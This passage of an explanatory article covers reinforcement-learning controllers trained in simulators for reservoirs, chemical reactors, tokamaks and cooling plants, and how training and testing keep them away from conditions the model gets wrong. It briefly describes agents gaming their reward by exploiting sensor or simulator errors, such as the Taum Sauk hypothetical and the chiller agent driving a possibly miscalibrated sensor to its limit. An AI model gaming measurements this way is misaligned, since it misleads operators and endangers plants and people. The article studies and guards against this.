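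On the evening of 13 December both pumps started. For about 12 minutes the recorded level hardly changed, although the pumps must have raised the water by some 60 centimetres. The sensors were most likely rising with the water. For months, readings had been more erratic when both pumps were running, which suggests that the flow was pushing the pipes around. One pump stopped automatically at 4:39 the next morning. At 5:15 a remote operator stopped the other by hand, just before it would have shut off automatically. The recorded level was then about a metre below the lowest part of the wall, but water was already flowing over it.

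A separate backup should have prevented this. Two probes near the top of the wall were supposed to stop the pumps if water reached them. But the probes were higher than the wall's lowest point, so the reservoir would overflow before they got wet. A software change also required both probes to be wet before the pumps would stop, when previously one had been enough. FERC noted that this removed a layer of redundancy.

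The overflow washed away the rock beneath the wall, and a gap about 200 metres wide opened in the embankment. The reservoir emptied in 25 minutes. More than a billion gallons of water ran down the mountain into a state park and swept away the park superintendent's house. ENR's *Independent Panel Named to Investigate Missouri Reservoir Failure* reports that three of the five people inside were injured, all three of them children. Nobody died, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Construction and controls played role in Taum Sauk reservoir collapse*. The flood came before dawn in December, when the campground was far emptier than in summer. Rebuilding the reservoir took until 2010 and cost about $490 million.

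AmerenUE measured the instruments' error on a couple of days in the autumn and set a fixed margin somewhat larger than that. The margin failed because the error varied with how the pumps were running and kept growing.

Whether an optimizer would have learned to exploit the displaced sensors depends on its reward. The sensors understated the amount of water, so moving them would have gained nothing for an agent rewarded for the measured level, but it would have helped one rewarded for the electricity sold the next day. An extra metre at the top of the reservoir is about 4% of its capacity, and that water generates real power. If starting both pumps together shifted the sensors, the agent would find that such starts tended to be followed by higher rewards, and it could learn to prefer them without representing the sensors. This is the same kind of feedback as in the simulated robot whose hard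 footfalls inflated its measured speed.

However, the agent could learn this only from the real plant or its records, because a simulator that models its sensors as firmly attached would never produce the effect. An agent trained in such a simulator would probably have filled the reservoir to the permitted reading and stopped, as the real operators did, with the same result.

The strength of the structure mattered as much as the instruments. Hendron and colleagues compare Taum Sauk with Cabin Creek, a pumped-storage dam in Colorado designed at about the same time. Pumps overfilled Cabin Creek too, but the dam survived. Its normal water level was well below the top of its rock embankment, while Taum Sauk routinely stored water against a thin concrete wall on top of the rock.

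### How far the comparison goes

An agent could cause an accident like these only if the plant has a dangerous state that looks acceptable in the agent's measurements or its digital twin, the agent takes the plant into that state, and the safeguards fail. The three accidents are good evidence that such states exist and that several safeguards can fail together. They provide almost no evidence about whether an agent would take a plant into such a state, because nobody in them was searching through possible operating states.

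These three accidents also make safeguards seem to fail more often than they do. They are famous because everything went wrong, and investigators rarely study the cases where nothing did. Texas City is unusual because the outcomes of other start-ups are also known. Crews filled the tower above the range of its gauge in 15 start-ups, and one of those ended in an explosion. One in 15 still isn't a usable accident rate, because the liquid never rose nearly as high in the other 14.

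The middle step could greatly change the odds. Suppose operators accidentally put a plant into a misleading state on one day in 100, and the safeguards fail one time in 1,000 when that happens. An accident would happen about once in 270 years. If an agent earned slightly more reward in that state and put the plant there every day, the same safeguards would fail about once in three years. These figures are invented, and they ignore the fact that somebody is likely to notice a state the plant enters every day. At Taum Sauk, though, people noticed and responded by adjusting the numbers.

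A reader could fairly object that sensors are the wrong lesson to draw from these accidents. The CSB mainly emphasized BP's budget cuts, poor maintenance, thin staffing and weak oversight. The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was probably exhausted. On that reading, Texas City is as much an argument for more automation as a warning about it, since software doesn't get tired and could have compared the flows into and out of the tower every second. Somebody would have had to program that comparison, and BP's existing control system could have made it without AI.

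## How can training keep an agent away from conditions the model gets wrong?

An agent that maximizes production in the hypothetical reactor tends to settle on recipes whose temperatures the digital twin underestimates. Engineers can counter this during training. The best-documented case in which they did so and then ran the agent on a real machine comes from nuclear fusion.

### Steering around a simulator's weak spots

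A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it keep its heat but makes it unstable, so the control system must adjust the magnets thousands of times a second. If control fails, the plasma collapses in a *disruption*, which can damage a large machine.

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) describes an agent that DeepMind built with the Swiss Plasma Center for TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The agent sets the voltages of 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. The team trained it in a simulator, usually for one to three days, and ran it on TCV with no further tuning.

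The simulator was generally accurate, but the team knew it represented some conditions badly, so they trained the agent to avoid these with a technique they call *learned-region avoidance*. The designers define the unwanted condition using quantities the simulator tracks. They then either lower the reward as the plasma approaches that condition, or stop the simulated run when it gets there and subtract a large penalty. The agent earns reward for every moment of good control, so when a run stops early it also loses the reward it would have earned afterwards. Over many runs, it learns to avoid the condition. The team enforced operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil, in the same way.

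One weak spot was the power supplies, which could get stuck and deliver no current for a while if the controller requested too little voltage when the current in a coil changed direction. Degrave and colleagues lowered the reward for currents near zero, and the agent learned to raise the voltage whenever it reversed a current, which prevented the sticking.

In a test of basic manoeuvres on TCV, the plasma's boundary was typically within 0.75 cm of its target, and the team had aimed to keep it within 2 cm. In another experiment, the method held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for a fifth of a second. Degrave and colleagues warn that this training gives no guarantee against disruptions, and they recommend separate protection for any machine that can't tolerate them.

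Learned-region avoidance works only for known weak spots. *Sim2real for Reinforcement Learning Driven Next Generation Networks* (Li, Thomas and colleagues, 2022), a telecommunications paper that reviews the TCV work, reports that the team discovered the region to avoid only by repeatedly training agents and trying them on the machine. This is acceptable on a research tokamak, where an experiment lasts a second or two and researchers expect some to fail, but in a chemical plant each failed trial could cause a process upset.

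The avoidance rule must also use quantities that the simulator gets right. In the reactor, a rule that stops every simulated run at 182 °C does nothing about a recipe whose peak temperature the twin underestimates. A rule against combining a high feed rate with warm cooling water would still work, because the twin takes those two values as inputs rather than predicting them.

### Training on many versions of the plant

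*Domain randomization* deals with errors whose likely size engineers can estimate. They list the simulator's uncertain parameters and choose a range for each. At the start of every simulated run, the training program draws a value for each parameter, keeps it fixed for that run, and hides it from the agent. The agent can't tune itself to one set of values, so it must learn a policy that scores well on average across all of them. Degrave and colleagues varied the plasma's electrical resistance, its pressure and the distribution of current inside it, within ranges taken from past experiments. They also added realistic noise and delays to the sensors and power supplies.

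For the reactor, engineers might vary the jacket's cooling capacity from 80% to 100% of its clean value and the reaction rate by 10% either way. The method maximizes the average reward, so whether the agent leaves enough room for a fouled jacket depends on how the reward is set. Suppose the randomization reproduces the twin's 4 °C error, and the agent must choose a temperature before seeing how hot the vessel gets. If the reward includes a $5,000 penalty for each day above 180 °C, a degree of margin costs $1,000 a day and saves at most about $500 in expected penalties, so the agent keeps no margin. The penalty would have to be about $39,000 for the agent to choose a margin that held the risk of exceeding 180 °C to 5%.

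The ranges matter too. If they are too wide, the agent runs the reactor cold all year to allow for a jacket that is never that dirty. If they are too narrow, the real plant may fall outside them or close to the edge. The second problem may have affected later work on TCV. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, tried to make the controllers more accurate by sharpening the reward, so that only very small errors scored well. They tested three versions on the simple task of holding a plasma's shape for one second:

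| Controller | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.688 cm | 1.209 cm |
| Updated training software | 0.350 cm | 0.698 cm |
| Updated software and sharper reward | 0.178 cm | 0.863 cm |

The sharper reward halved the error in simulation but raised it by about a quarter on the machine. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's resistance that day was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the more finely tuned policy was less robust to this. Each hardware figure comes from a single experiment, so the increase may be partly due to chance, but it is also what one would expect from optimizing harder against an imperfect model.

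On a more complicated shape, the sharper reward cut the error in placing two key points of the magnetic field from 3.66 to 1.74 cm on the machine, although the simulator had predicted 0.27 cm. The plasma also began to oscillate vertically and disrupted 0.58 seconds after the agent took over.

To save time, Tracey and colleagues split long training runs into shorter pieces, each starting with fresh coil currents. An agent could have exploited these resets by learning to drive the coils too hard near the end of a piece. Part of the training still used full-length runs, and the team watched for this behaviour but did not see it in simulation or on TCV.

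Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained two generations of controllers for DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. Their results suggest that how engineers vary a parameter matters as much as its range. For the first generation, they varied the plasma's starting temperature, but the simulated plasma had no extra heating and cooled during every run. On the real machine, these controllers made larger errors as heating raised the plasma's pressure. In one experiment with more heating than the reference case, the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall. For the second generation, the team scaled measured temperature and density profiles by a random factor and held them constant throughout each run. These controllers kept the boundary within about 1.5 cm of its target, and changes in heating had no visible effect on the plasma's position. Subbotin and colleagues conclude that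 the randomized ranges define where operators can rely on a controller. They suggest that a fusion power plant treat any condition outside its normal range as a failure and activate its protection systems.

A real plant can also follow different equations from the simulator's, and varying the simulator's parameters doesn't cover that. Choi, Nam and Seo studied this case in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026). They trained a policy to control the plasma's stored energy and its *safety factor*, a measure of the magnetic field's twist that affects stability, in a simulated tokamak the size of ITER, the international machine under construction in France. During training, they varied some plasma parameters and the accuracy of the controls. They then ran the policy, without retraining, on two altered plants with different heat transport equations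 and different density, heating and edge conditions. Its combined error was 3.17% on the original plant, and 5.30% and 4.25% on the altered ones.

These figures aren't strictly comparable, because each plant had its own set of targets. Choi and colleagues report only one training run and have not tried the policy on a real tokamak. The result is still encouraging, because it suggests that a policy that reacts to measurements can tolerate some errors that weren't randomized in training.

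However, relying on measurements makes a policy vulnerable to sensor errors. In another test, Choi and colleagues added a false 50 megajoules (MJ) to the stored-energy reading. The policy cut the heating until the reading was back near its target of 270 MJ, which left the true energy at about 223 MJ. When the reading was 50 MJ too low, the true energy rose to about 318 MJ. Choi and colleagues describe these responses as appropriate, and the responses do show that the policy uses feedback. But if the reactor's temperature sensor read low, a policy like this would overheat the vessel.

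### Penalizing disagreement between models

A twin that consists of a neural network fitted to plant records has no physical parameters to randomize. Engineers can instead train an *ensemble*, several networks that each start from different random weights or learn from a different sample of the records. The networks tend to agree where records are plentiful and diverge where they are scarce. During the agent's training, the program measures the spread u of their predictions and replaces the reward r with

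r − λu,

where λ is the price of a unit of disagreement. MOPO, a method from 2020, works this way.

In the earlier reactor example, the twin's error had a standard deviation of 3 °C for the 90 familiar recipes and 9 °C for the ten unfamiliar ones. If the ensemble's spread matches these figures and the penalty is $1,645 a day for each degree of spread, a familiar recipe loses about $4,900 a day and an unfamiliar one about $14,800. An unfamiliar recipe therefore has to look almost 10 °C cooler than a familiar one to score higher.

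Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, train their agent on an ensemble of networks without penalizing it where the networks disagree. Like the model used by Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, the networks are learned from past experiments. Sonker, Hu and colleagues fitted 25 networks to about 16,000 experiments at DIII-D, and each simulated run uses one picked at random. They argue that the agent gets more variable rewards where the networks disagree, so an explicit penalty is unnecessary. But variable rewards deter an agent that maximizes its average reward only if the bad outcomes lower that average more than the good ones raise it. They have run the resulting controllers on DIII-D, which shows that the approach is feasible on real hardware.

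Both versions depend on the networks making different mistakes. In the vinyl acetate experiment by Dake and colleagues, 20 copies of each model agreed closely but still contained false optima, so penalizing their disagreement would have done little to keep an agent away from those optima. An ensemble that mixed physical and statistical models would probably reveal more errors, because its members would share fewer of them.

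### Staying where the data are

A stricter approach is to forbid the agent from leaving the twin's *validity domain*, the conditions that the twin's data cover. Engineers define a boundary around the data, and the training program either rejects any action that would cross it or ends the run when the agent reaches it.

The simplest boundary is a box made from each variable's highest and lowest recorded values. Suppose the reactor has run at up to 110% of its normal feed rate in winter, with cooling water at 8 °C, and at up to 95% in summer, with water at 24 °C. The box allows a 110% feed rate with 24 °C water, the combination most likely to overheat the vessel. A *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the data, excludes that combination but allows a 102.5% feed rate with 16 °C water. If the plant has only run in midwinter and midsummer, it has no data near 16 °C.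 A rule that requires several past records close to every proposed setting would exclude that setting too. With dozens of variables, though, almost every new setting is far from all the old ones, so engineers have to decide which differences matter.

All these boundaries assume the twin is accurate wherever it has data. In the worst cases, the vinyl acetate optimizer lost more than half the profit even though it stayed within its data. Records also go out of date, since data from a clean jacket don't describe a fouled one.

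Like the model, a policy is reliable only under certain conditions, which engineers can map by running it on many tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) tested a controller for starting up the EAST tokamak on 1,024 simulated scenarios. The controller formed the intended type of plasma in at least 98% of scenarios with a target current below 300 kiloamperes, but in only 59% of those above. Operators could use such a map to decide which requests to refuse, but the map contains the simulator's errors because it was made in the same simulator that trained the controller.

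### How large should the margin be?

Engineers can also allow for the twin's error by keeping a *back-off*, a margin between the planned operating point and the limit. For a single recipe, the back-off depends on the standard deviation of the twin's error, which is 4 °C, and the acceptable chance of exceeding 180 °C, say 5%. A normally distributed error is more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time, so the back-off is 1.645 × 4, or 6.6 °C. The engineer adds heat until the twin predicts 173.4 °C and gives up $6,600 a day compared with running at a predicted 180 °C.

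This assumes that the engineer fixed the recipe in advance. For the recipe with the lowest predicted peak among 100 recipes, the twin underestimates the peak by about 10 °C on average. With a back-off of 6.6 °C, that recipe's true peak averages about 183 °C, and the chance of exceeding the limit is 99.4% instead of 5%.

The chosen recipe has the largest of the 100 errors, so it stays within the limit only if all 100 errors are smaller than the back-off, b. For a 95% chance of that, the engineer needs F(b)¹⁰⁰ = 0.95, where F(b) is the probability that one error is smaller than b. F(b) must then be about 0.9995, which requires a back-off of 3.28 standard deviations, or about 13.1 °C, and now costs $13,100 a day.

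| Recipes compared | Back-off for a 5% risk | Cost per day | Average true peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 °C | $6,600 | 173.4 °C |
| 10 | 10.3 °C | $10,300 | 175.9 °C |
| 100 | 13.1 °C | $13,100 | 176.9 °C |
| 10,000 | 17.6 °C | $17,600 | 177.8 °C |

These figures assume independent errors and equal true peaks. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the back-off for 100 recipes falls to about 9.5 °C. A learning agent doesn't compare a countable list of recipes, so engineers can't look up its back-off in such a table. They could estimate it from the gap between predicted and measured peaks at settings that earlier agents chose. The twin's average error over routine operation would give too small a margin.

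### Correcting the twin with plant measurements

*Modifier adaptation* uses measurements from the plant to correct the twin at the point where the optimizer wants to operate. Let u be the settings, Φ(u) the twin's predicted profit, and G(u) the predicted peak minus its limit, so that G must not be positive. The engineers run the plant at settings uₖ, let it become steady, and calculate three corrections, or modifiers:

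ε = G_plant(uₖ) − G(uₖ)

λ_G = ∇G_plant(uₖ) − ∇G(uₖ)

λ_Φ = ∇Φ_plant(uₖ) − ∇Φ(uₖ)

The first is the error in the predicted value, and the other two are errors in the slopes (∇ stands for the slope with respect to each setting). The optimizer then finds the settings u that maximize

Φ(u) + λ_Φ·(u − uₖ)

subject to

G(u) + ε + λ_G·(u − uₖ) ≤ 0.

The engineers apply the result, measure again and repeat. If the settings stop changing, the corrected model matches the plant's values and slopes at those settings, so the stopping rules that hold in the model also hold in the plant. Refitting the twin's parameters can't guarantee this.

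Suppose the twin predicts a peak of 170 °C at a cautious reactor setting, but the measured peak is 174 °C, so ε is 4 °C. If the twin predicts that the peak rises by 1 °C for each degree added to the temperature setting, correcting only the value would let the optimizer raise the setting by six degrees before the predicted peak reached the 180 °C limit. But if the real peak rises by 1.2 °C per degree, it would reach 181.2 °C. With the slope correction of 0.2, the optimizer stops after five degrees, when the peak is exactly 180 °C.

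The difficulty is measuring the plant's slopes. The direct way is to change one setting at a time, which takes three steady runs per update for a plant with two settings and 21 for a plant with 20. Noise makes this harder. If each measurement of daily profit has a standard deviation of $500, two runs one degree apart give a slope with a standard deviation of about $700 per degree, compared with a true slope of $1,000. Running them five degrees apart reduces this to about $140, but takes the reactor further from where it normally operates.

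Modifier adaptation doesn't guarantee that the intermediate steps stay within the limit, so engineers usually move only part of the way to each new optimum. Its corrections also become wrong when conditions change, as the fixed sensor correction at Taum Sauk did. And if the temperature sensor reads low, the method adjusts the twin to match the wrong temperature.

Engineers can apply the modifiers to the twin and retrain a learning agent on it. Fast controllers often have a simpler correction called *integral action*, which adds up past error and keeps adjusting the output until the error disappears. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) describes a policy that controlled the vertical position of real plasmas, with an integral term added outside the neural network to compensate for differences between the simulator and the machine. Integral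 action removes a steady offset from a target but doesn't find a more profitable target.

### Adjusting a proven recipe

Another way to restrict an agent is to let it change only the numbers in an established operating procedure. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) tried this on a simulated reactor that makes a polymer in batches. Their recipe had three phases and 14 adjustable numbers, such as how fast to increase the feed, what temperature to hold and how strongly the basic controllers should react. The agent set the numbers for each phase, and ordinary controllers carried out the recipe.

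For comparison, they trained 288 agents that set the feed and the cooling temperatures directly. Only 58 of them completed all 50 test batches within the five hours allowed for each, and only two of those 58 broke a limit in less than 5% of the recorded states. The best direct agent broke a limit in 1.54% of states and took longer than a fixed manual recipe. The three recipe-based agents, each trained for a slightly different goal, broke no limits in the tests and on average finished a batch more than an hour faster than the manual recipe.

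The comparison favours recipes somewhat. Brandner and Lucia modelled theirs on the behaviour of a near-optimal controller that had a perfect model, so the recipe already contained much of the answer. Having no violations in 50 batches is also compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 6%. More importantly, the agents were trained and tested on the same simulated reactor. The experiment shows that a recipe makes limits much easier to learn, but not how a recipe-based agent handles errors in its model.

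The method assumes that experts have checked the range allowed for each number, but an agent might choose the extremes of several ranges at once, a combination nobody has checked. A recipe also can't cover events its writers didn't foresee, such as a cooling pump that fails halfway through a batch. For the invented reactor, a choice of ten approved recipes would need a back-off of 10.3 °C instead of the 13.1 °C needed for a choice of 100. If the plant had already run all ten, engineers could use the measured peaks and keep an even smaller margin.

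### Does caution remove the economic gain?

Plant owners install these agents partly to recover the margins that human operators leave. A 13.1 °C back-off gives up some of that margin, but most of its $13,100 daily cost is income that the plant could never have earned within its 180 °C limit. With no back-off, the best-looking of 100 recipes would reach 190 °C on average, and running above the limit would account for about $10,000 of that income. Compared with running at exactly 180 °C, the cautious plant gives up about $3,100 a day.

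That is still more than $1.1 million a year, but the plant can recover some of it by measuring. Once the chosen recipe has run with the full back-off, the engineers know its true peak temperature to within the sensor's accuracy. If the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 1 °C, a margin of 1.6 °C keeps the risk at 5% and recovers about $1,500 a day.

In a series of experiments on the TCV tokamak, performance was better when plans allowed for errors. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to plan how to shut a plasma down quickly, which tends to push it towards instability. One early plan failed because the gap between the plasma and the inner wall differed slightly from the planned value. The difference made the vertical instability grow about ten times faster,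 and the plasma disrupted.

The team then added random gap errors to the training. A later plan stayed stable when similar errors occurred on the machine. With no gap error, the failed plan had been more stable than the later one, so its advantage depended on perfect control. On the last day of experiments, the plans for the standard plasma shut it down faster than the original procedure did, without a disruption. There were only nine experiments, and the team also retrained its simulator on new data during the series. It is unclear how much the added errors contributed to the speed, but they didn't prevent the improvement.

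Brandner and Lucia's restricted agents also beat the manual recipe. But the fastest controller in their study had a perfect model and no recipe to follow, so the restriction probably slowed the agents somewhat. An owner with a perfect model would lose money by restricting the agent.

The back-off sometimes costs more than the agent's new recipe would gain. Suppose the twin predicts that the new recipe would earn $8,000 a day more than one the plant already runs safely near its limit. If the new recipe needs a back-off of 13.1 °C, switching would lose about $5,000 a day at first. The owner should then keep the old recipe unless a cautious trial is likely to justify a much smaller back-off.

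## How can a policy be tested before it controls a real plant?

A trial on the real plant can do damage, so engineers run safer tests first. Each test can find faults that the earlier ones miss.

| Test | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mass and energy balances | Heat or material that vanishes in the twin | Wrong values that still balance |
| Trivial policies | A score that takes no skill to earn | An exploit that does take skill |
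| Second simulator | Gains that depend on one twin's errors | Errors that both simulators share |
| Search for the worst conditions | Rare combinations that defeat the policy | Failures the simulator can't show |
| Shadow mode | Bad data, forbidden or strange recommendations | The plant's response to those recommendations |
| Operator-approved actions | Wrong predictions, one action at a time | Results of the actions operators refuse |
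| Limited closed-loop trial | Effects of the agent's own sequences of actions | Rare accidents and slow wear |

### Tests in simulation

A good score in the training twin is no evidence that the twin is right. The agent chose its actions because the twin predicted good results for them, and another run in the same twin only repeats that prediction. The twin predicts a peak of 180 °C for the top-scoring of the reactor's 100 recipes every time engineers run it, but the true peak averages 190 °C. Testing the agent with new weather or a new feed composition can show that it has learned its training scenarios too closely, but the twin simulates the new scenarios with the same faulty equations.

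Engineers should check the heat and material balances on the trained agent's own runs, because the agent may have found the one sequence of actions in which heat disappears from the simulation.

Testers can check the score by running trivial policies, as Ding and Do did for neutron instruments with no-model probes. For the reactor, one policy might hold every setting at its maximum, another might repeat yesterday's settings regardless of the sensor readings, and a third might cause a trip in the first minute. None of them should score nearly as well as the trained agent.

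The next step is to run the policy in a simulator that somebody else built. Suppose this second simulator also has errors with a standard deviation of 4 °C, independent of the first one's. On average, it would predict a peak of 190 °C for the winning recipe, which reveals the whole 10 °C gap. But if the two simulators' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second one underestimates that recipe's peak by 8 °C on average and predicts 182 °C. Simulators tend to share errors when their builders used the same reaction data or calibrated them with the same sensors, so a second copy of the software from the same vendor is a weak check.

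Repeated use also weakens the check. If the engineers submit 20 agents and keep the one with the lowest peak in the second simulator, they are optimizing against that simulator too. If the agents' true peaks are equal and the simulator's errors are independent, the simulator will underpredict the chosen agent's peak by about 7.5 °C on average. Limiting the number of attempts helps, as does holding back a third simulator for the final candidate.

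### Searching for the worst conditions

Random test runs are bad at finding rare failures. If a policy fails in one of every 10,000 sets of conditions, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 random runs will all miss the failure. Engineers can instead use an optimizer to search for the conditions that produce the highest peak temperature, varying the cooling-water temperature, the feed composition, the sensor errors and the moment a pump fails. They have to keep these within plausible ranges, or the search will find failures they already know about, such as the reactor overheating without any cooling water.

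In 2026, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues from the University of Sheffield and Rolls-Royce used a milder version of this idea in *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*. They studied what a submarine's reactor could do after losing a coolant pump, a fault that can force a shutdown. The reactor could instead keep producing some power while the coolant circulates by itself, with warm liquid rising and cool liquid sinking, but the boat's tilt alters the flow and can push the temperature past its limit.

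The simplified simulation replaces the reactor with eight heaters, four in each of two pipe loops. An agent receives the tilt and the recent temperatures as input and turns heaters on or off. It gets a point for every heater that is on and a fixed penalty whenever the temperature reaches the limit.

During training, the researchers falsified the agent's temperature readings by up to 1 °C, choosing the errors that made its choice of action most uncertain. They then tested the agent with larger errors. After the start-up transient, it kept the temperature below the limit with errors of 4 °C, but larger errors pushed the temperature above the limit. An agent trained on accurate readings lost reward faster as the errors grew. In another run, the researchers weakened a heat exchanger, and the agent responded by turning heaters off.

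Montana and colleagues present the noise test as a test of robustness to modelling errors, but the errors were in the readings. Apart from the injected fault, the simulated physics was the same in training and testing, so the 4 °C figure is little evidence of how the agent would cope if the simulator modelled the circulation incorrectly. Choi and colleagues' tokamak study came closer to testing that because it altered the plant's equations.

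The researchers also recorded 6,000 of the policy's decisions and fitted a decision tree, a chain of if-then rules, which reproduced up to 97% of them. The tree showed that the agent would turn on every heater if one loop were much hotter than the other. The simulated physics prevents such a difference, so the agent had never been penalized for this rule, and Montana and colleagues consider it arguably not a concern. But if one loop's thermometer broke and suddenly read far too low while the other loop was near its limit, the agent might turn on every heater. Testers should feed a policy some readings that the simulator never produces.

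### What shadow mode leaves out

In shadow mode, the agent receives live plant data and logs its recommendations while the operators or the existing controller keep running the plant. This is often the first time the agent receives data from real sensors. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) report that a building's cooling plant had gaps in its data, physically impossible values, sensors stuck on one reading, and sensors whose units differed from those in the constraints. Shadow mode can reveal all of these problems, as well as recommendations that break a rule or seem odd to an experienced operator.

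A shadow test, in which the agent makes recommendations that operators don't carry out, can't show how the plant would respond. Suppose the agent recommends raising the reactor's feed by 2%. The operators leave the feed alone, the vessel stays at 175 °C, and nobody learns whether the digital twin's forecast for the higher feed was right. At the next step the agent recommends another 2% increase from the same starting point, so the test never reaches the unfamiliar conditions that 20 successive increases would produce. After a month, the log holds thousands of recommendations, but none of their effects on the plant have been tested.

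Engineers can use the same month to check the twin's predictions for the actions the operators took, but good accuracy there may not carry over to the agent's actions. Luo and colleagues had this problem with their prediction model. The building's old controller followed fixed rules, so many settings hardly varied in its records. The networks learned to make accurate predictions from the other measurements, often without using the settings at all, which made the predictions useless for choosing settings.

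The team's remedy was a set of unit tests. Each test changes one setting in a recorded situation, for example by moving a chiller's target temperature half a degree Fahrenheit, and compares the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expect. The team made the average result on these tests its main criterion for deploying a new model, and accepted a larger overall prediction error if the model correctly predicted the effects of changing settings. A process plant could run the same kind of test on its twin before shadow mode begins.

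### The cooling trials

Luo and colleagues' paper describes two live trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a supplier of building-management systems. Google had already used a similar agent to cool its data centres by 2018. The new trials took place at a university, where one plant cools several buildings, and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. One trial ran between July and November 2021.

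The team had no accurate simulator of either plant, so the agent learned first from less than a year of the old controller's records and then from its own operation. The trials therefore do not test whether a policy trained in a digital twin works on real equipment. They are still relevant because the agent chose its actions by searching a learned model, and an optimizer can exploit errors in such a model.

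Every five minutes, the agent chose values for 12 settings, including chiller temperatures, water flow and the number of pumps running. It went through these steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met 59 fixed constraints.
2. Ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use and 24 constrained readings, such as water temperatures, over the next 15 minutes.
3. For each reading with an upper limit u, the program took the networks' average prediction μ and their standard deviation σ, and rejected the combination unless μ + σ ≤ u.
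4. From what remained, it usually picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement. In 5% of cases it tried something promising but uncertain, to gather data.

If the water must stay below 7.2 °C and the networks predict 6.9 °C on average, the combination passes when the standard deviation of their predictions is 0.2 °C and fails when it is 0.5 °C. One standard deviation is a thin margin for a choice among 100,000 candidates, because selection favours errors that make a candidate look better than it is. But the building managers, unlike the owner of the reactor, could tolerate a small breach of the limit.

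To measure the savings, the team alternated days between the agent and Trane's rule-based controller for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after every switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it broke the constraints on readings about as often as Trane's controller did. Trane's controller had been tuned beforehand, so the savings over an average plant might be larger. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment runs near capacity and there is less to optimize. Three months in a season of changing weather are not enough to establish the savings for a whole year.

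Much of the paper describes what went wrong. The facility managers had never needed to write down every constraint before, and some of those they wrote conflicted, which at times left no permitted action. Others were stricter than the limits the old controller kept to in practice. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the team wrote rules for switching chillers instead of leaving the decision to the model. The model could learn some relationships only after the team discarded the old controller's data, although there was about ten times as much of it as of the remaining data. The trials were too short to test any of these fixes separately.

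In the paper, the water temperature limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C) applied to a sensor in the main supply pipe, but the sensors inside the chillers read 2 °F higher. The agent learned to set the chillers to 47 °F, which brought the main sensor's reading to exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as a success in correcting for a miscalibrated sensor. They are right if the main sensor was accurate, but if it read 2 °F low, the agent was delivering water 2 °F above the limit. The agent's data would have been identical in both cases, so only a third thermometer could distinguish them.

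The team proposed building simulators of cooling plants to check new models before deployment, and some members had begun that work by 2022.

### From a simulator to a distillation column

Yokogawa's trial at a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, began in a simulator. The plant belonged to JSR, whose rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. One of the plant's distillation columns purifies butadiene, an ingredient of the rubber. Conventional controllers had not kept the column's liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

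According to Yokogawa (2022), the companies modelled the plant from its design information and trained a reinforcement-learning agent to operate the valves in that model. They checked the agent against past operating data, including how it would have acted when problems occurred, and then against live data. They also asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions.

Operators then carried out the agent's decisions for six months. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, describes them reviewing the recommended valve settings and typing in the ones they accepted. Unlike shadow mode, this stage shows how the plant responds to the agent's own actions, and a person can stop a bad one. But an action that an operator rejects produces no result, so the agent's strangest recommendations remain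 untested until it has direct control.

Direct control began on 17 January 2022 and lasted 35 days, with no manual takeover and no product that missed its specification. The operators only monitored. Rules limited what the agent could do, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and the operators could switch back to conventional control. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Those movements turned out well, but such calls are worth recording because the plant has no data on actions that no operator has tried.

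Over the following year, the agent kept the column stable while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. It used 40% less steam than manual control had used to maintain the liquid level. ENEOS Materials then formally adopted the agent (Yokogawa, 2023). By the time of a 2026 conference talk, it had been in routine use for more than four years without problems related to the model.

The accounts don't quite agree on which model produced that record. According to the 2023 announcement, the agent remained usable without changes after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. According to the staff interview, a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. The difference matters because a retrained model needs its own approval, and its predecessor's clean record is only partial evidence for approving it.

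All of these figures come from the vendor and its customer. Even so, four years of routine use is strong evidence that an agent trained in a simulator can run a real column. This agent had to keep a level near its target while saving steam, so it had less incentive to push towards a dangerous limit than the reactor agent, for which every degree is worth $1,000 a day.

### What a month without incidents proves

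The earlier calculation for plant-years also applies to a trial. If incidents happen at random at a constant rate and none occur during the trial, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is about three divided by the time observed. For 840 hours, the limit is about 31 incidents a year, or one every 12 days.

| True rate of incidents | Chance of a clean 30 days | Chance of a clean four years |
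|---|---|---|
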